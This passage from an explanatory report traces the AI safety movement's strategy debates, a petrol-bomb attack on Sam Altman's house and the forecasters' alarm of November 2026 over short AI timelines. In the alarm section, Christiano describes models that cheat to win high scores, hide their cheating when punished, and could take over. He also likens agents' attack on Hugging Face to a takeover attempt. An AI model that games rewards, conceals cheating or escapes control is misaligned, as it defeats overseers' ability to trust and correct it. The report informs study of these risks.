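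Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned decades ago not to trust industry. He thought some people in AI safety still made the mistake of sorting the leading companies into good and bad. He believed a pause was already popular and that organisers had to turn that support into action without letting the issue become partisan, as climate change had in the United States. Joseph Miller of Pause AI UK was encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which overcame powerful economic interests. But that campaign took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to get its first major law, and many people in the AI safety movement don't expect to have that long.

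In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht opposed building a popular movement at all. He argued that such a movement needs a simple, fixed demand, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement built on a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been out of date. He also argued that supporters need to see whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He expected people with more tangible grievances to take over such a movement.

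He also feared that organising support would discredit the support that already existed. In his account, the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws partly because public opposition looked genuine. If donors had visibly organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. He preferred narrow groups with their own members, such as the youth organisation Encode.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues the opposite. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever had organised voters would shape the result. Anger at the companies was already widespread, and without an organised outlet it could turn violent. That April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's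 chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Both sides can cite the attack, because Leicht had warned that the public would blame the whole field for its most extreme followers.

Leicht's prediction about tangible grievances looks fairly good after the October walkout, where many protesters talked about data centres and schools, but the movement's central demand remained alongside these concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. In September 2025 they published a book for general readers, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that September. The meeting may not have caused it, but the bill shows that a politician who appeals to broad anger at technology companies can also take up the fear of extinction.

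This is the best-documented shift in strategy of the three. Critics inside the field had complained about its isolation well before the shift. Transformer cites a survey from around 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named "being too insular" among the community's main mistakes. Advocates and opponents of turning to the public published their reasons in 2025, a year before the surge of attention in September 2026. The movement added public advocacy while continuing the inside game.

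### The alarm of November 2026

In November 2026 several of the field's best-known forecasters became much more frightened. Mother Jones described a community that now feared the worst within the next few years rather than in about a decade, though most members still did not expect a catastrophe within months.

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and was head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre until 2026. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but was speaking for himself in three public lectures, which 80,000 Hours reprinted in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought the chance was about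 even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stressed that this was a personal judgement, because nobody has a model that could be used to calculate the number.

Christiano argued that because developers reward high scores, models learn to pursue them and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers punish cheating, he said, some models learn to cheat less visibly. He thought the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to seize permanent control. He thought developers should probably slow down now.

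Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She is married to Christiano, which Mother Jones mentions to show how small this circle is. Their warnings are not fully independent of each other, and the forecast that attracted the most attention is not fully independent of them either.

That forecast came from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5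 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason. From its estimates of the speedup and AI's share of it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

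They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Four simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to histories that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, gave a median of February 2027. The rough agreement carries less weight because most of the methods draw on data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of it. The group published quickly and said there might be errors, but thought they were unlikely to change the conclusion.

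Other people who follow AI closely were less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thought some people were overreacting and others were only now accepting evidence they should have accepted months before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil on whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 by rapidly improving itself. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at about 20 per cent.

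In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the forecasts of short timelines. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that AI manages much shorter tasks in OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam cannot show that the same is true there.

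### Losing while growing

The people raising the alarm belong to a movement with more money, staff and public attention than it had in 2023. They can still think they are losing, because they judge success by whether the risk of catastrophe falls rather than by the movement's size.

When the expected deadline moves closer, the movement can lose more working time than it gains by growing. Suppose 1,000 people have four years to solve a problem, which gives them 4,000 person-years of work. If their number doubles but the deadline moves to one year away, they have only 2,000. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in one update, and nobody could have hired enough people in those weeks to make up for the lost time.

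By the same reasoning, members' mood is a poor measure of the movement's strength. If Naam is right, a mistaken forecast may be making them feel that they are losing. It is also unclear who has lost. *Have we already lost?* counts the cause as lost if catastrophe is likely and outside the community's control, but a commenter pointed out that other people might still prevent it. For example, a government that had never listened to the movement could act to prevent catastrophe after an accident.

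Despair could make people leave, or it could make them work harder while there is time. The public statements of November suggest the second. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours begged worried listeners to "get off the sidelines", preferably by taking a full-time job on the problem. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. After Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Coefficient Giving also cited forecasts of short AI timelines as its main reason for spending more.

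The AI Futures Project has moved from forecasting to advocacy. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were not recommending anything. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario it did recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought it worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen, so he was already pessimistic about the plan when it was published. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay, but four months after publication the group feared they had much less time than that.

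This evidence comes from a small group of people who publish forecasts or write about strategy on LessWrong, and they are not representative of the movement. Someone who has lost hope and found another job has little reason to post about it. No published data show how many people left AI safety work in 2026, or why. By December, the November alarm was still too recent to have affected most decisions about jobs. If it drives people out, safety groups should start losing experienced staff during 2027 without a matching rise in safety work elsewhere.
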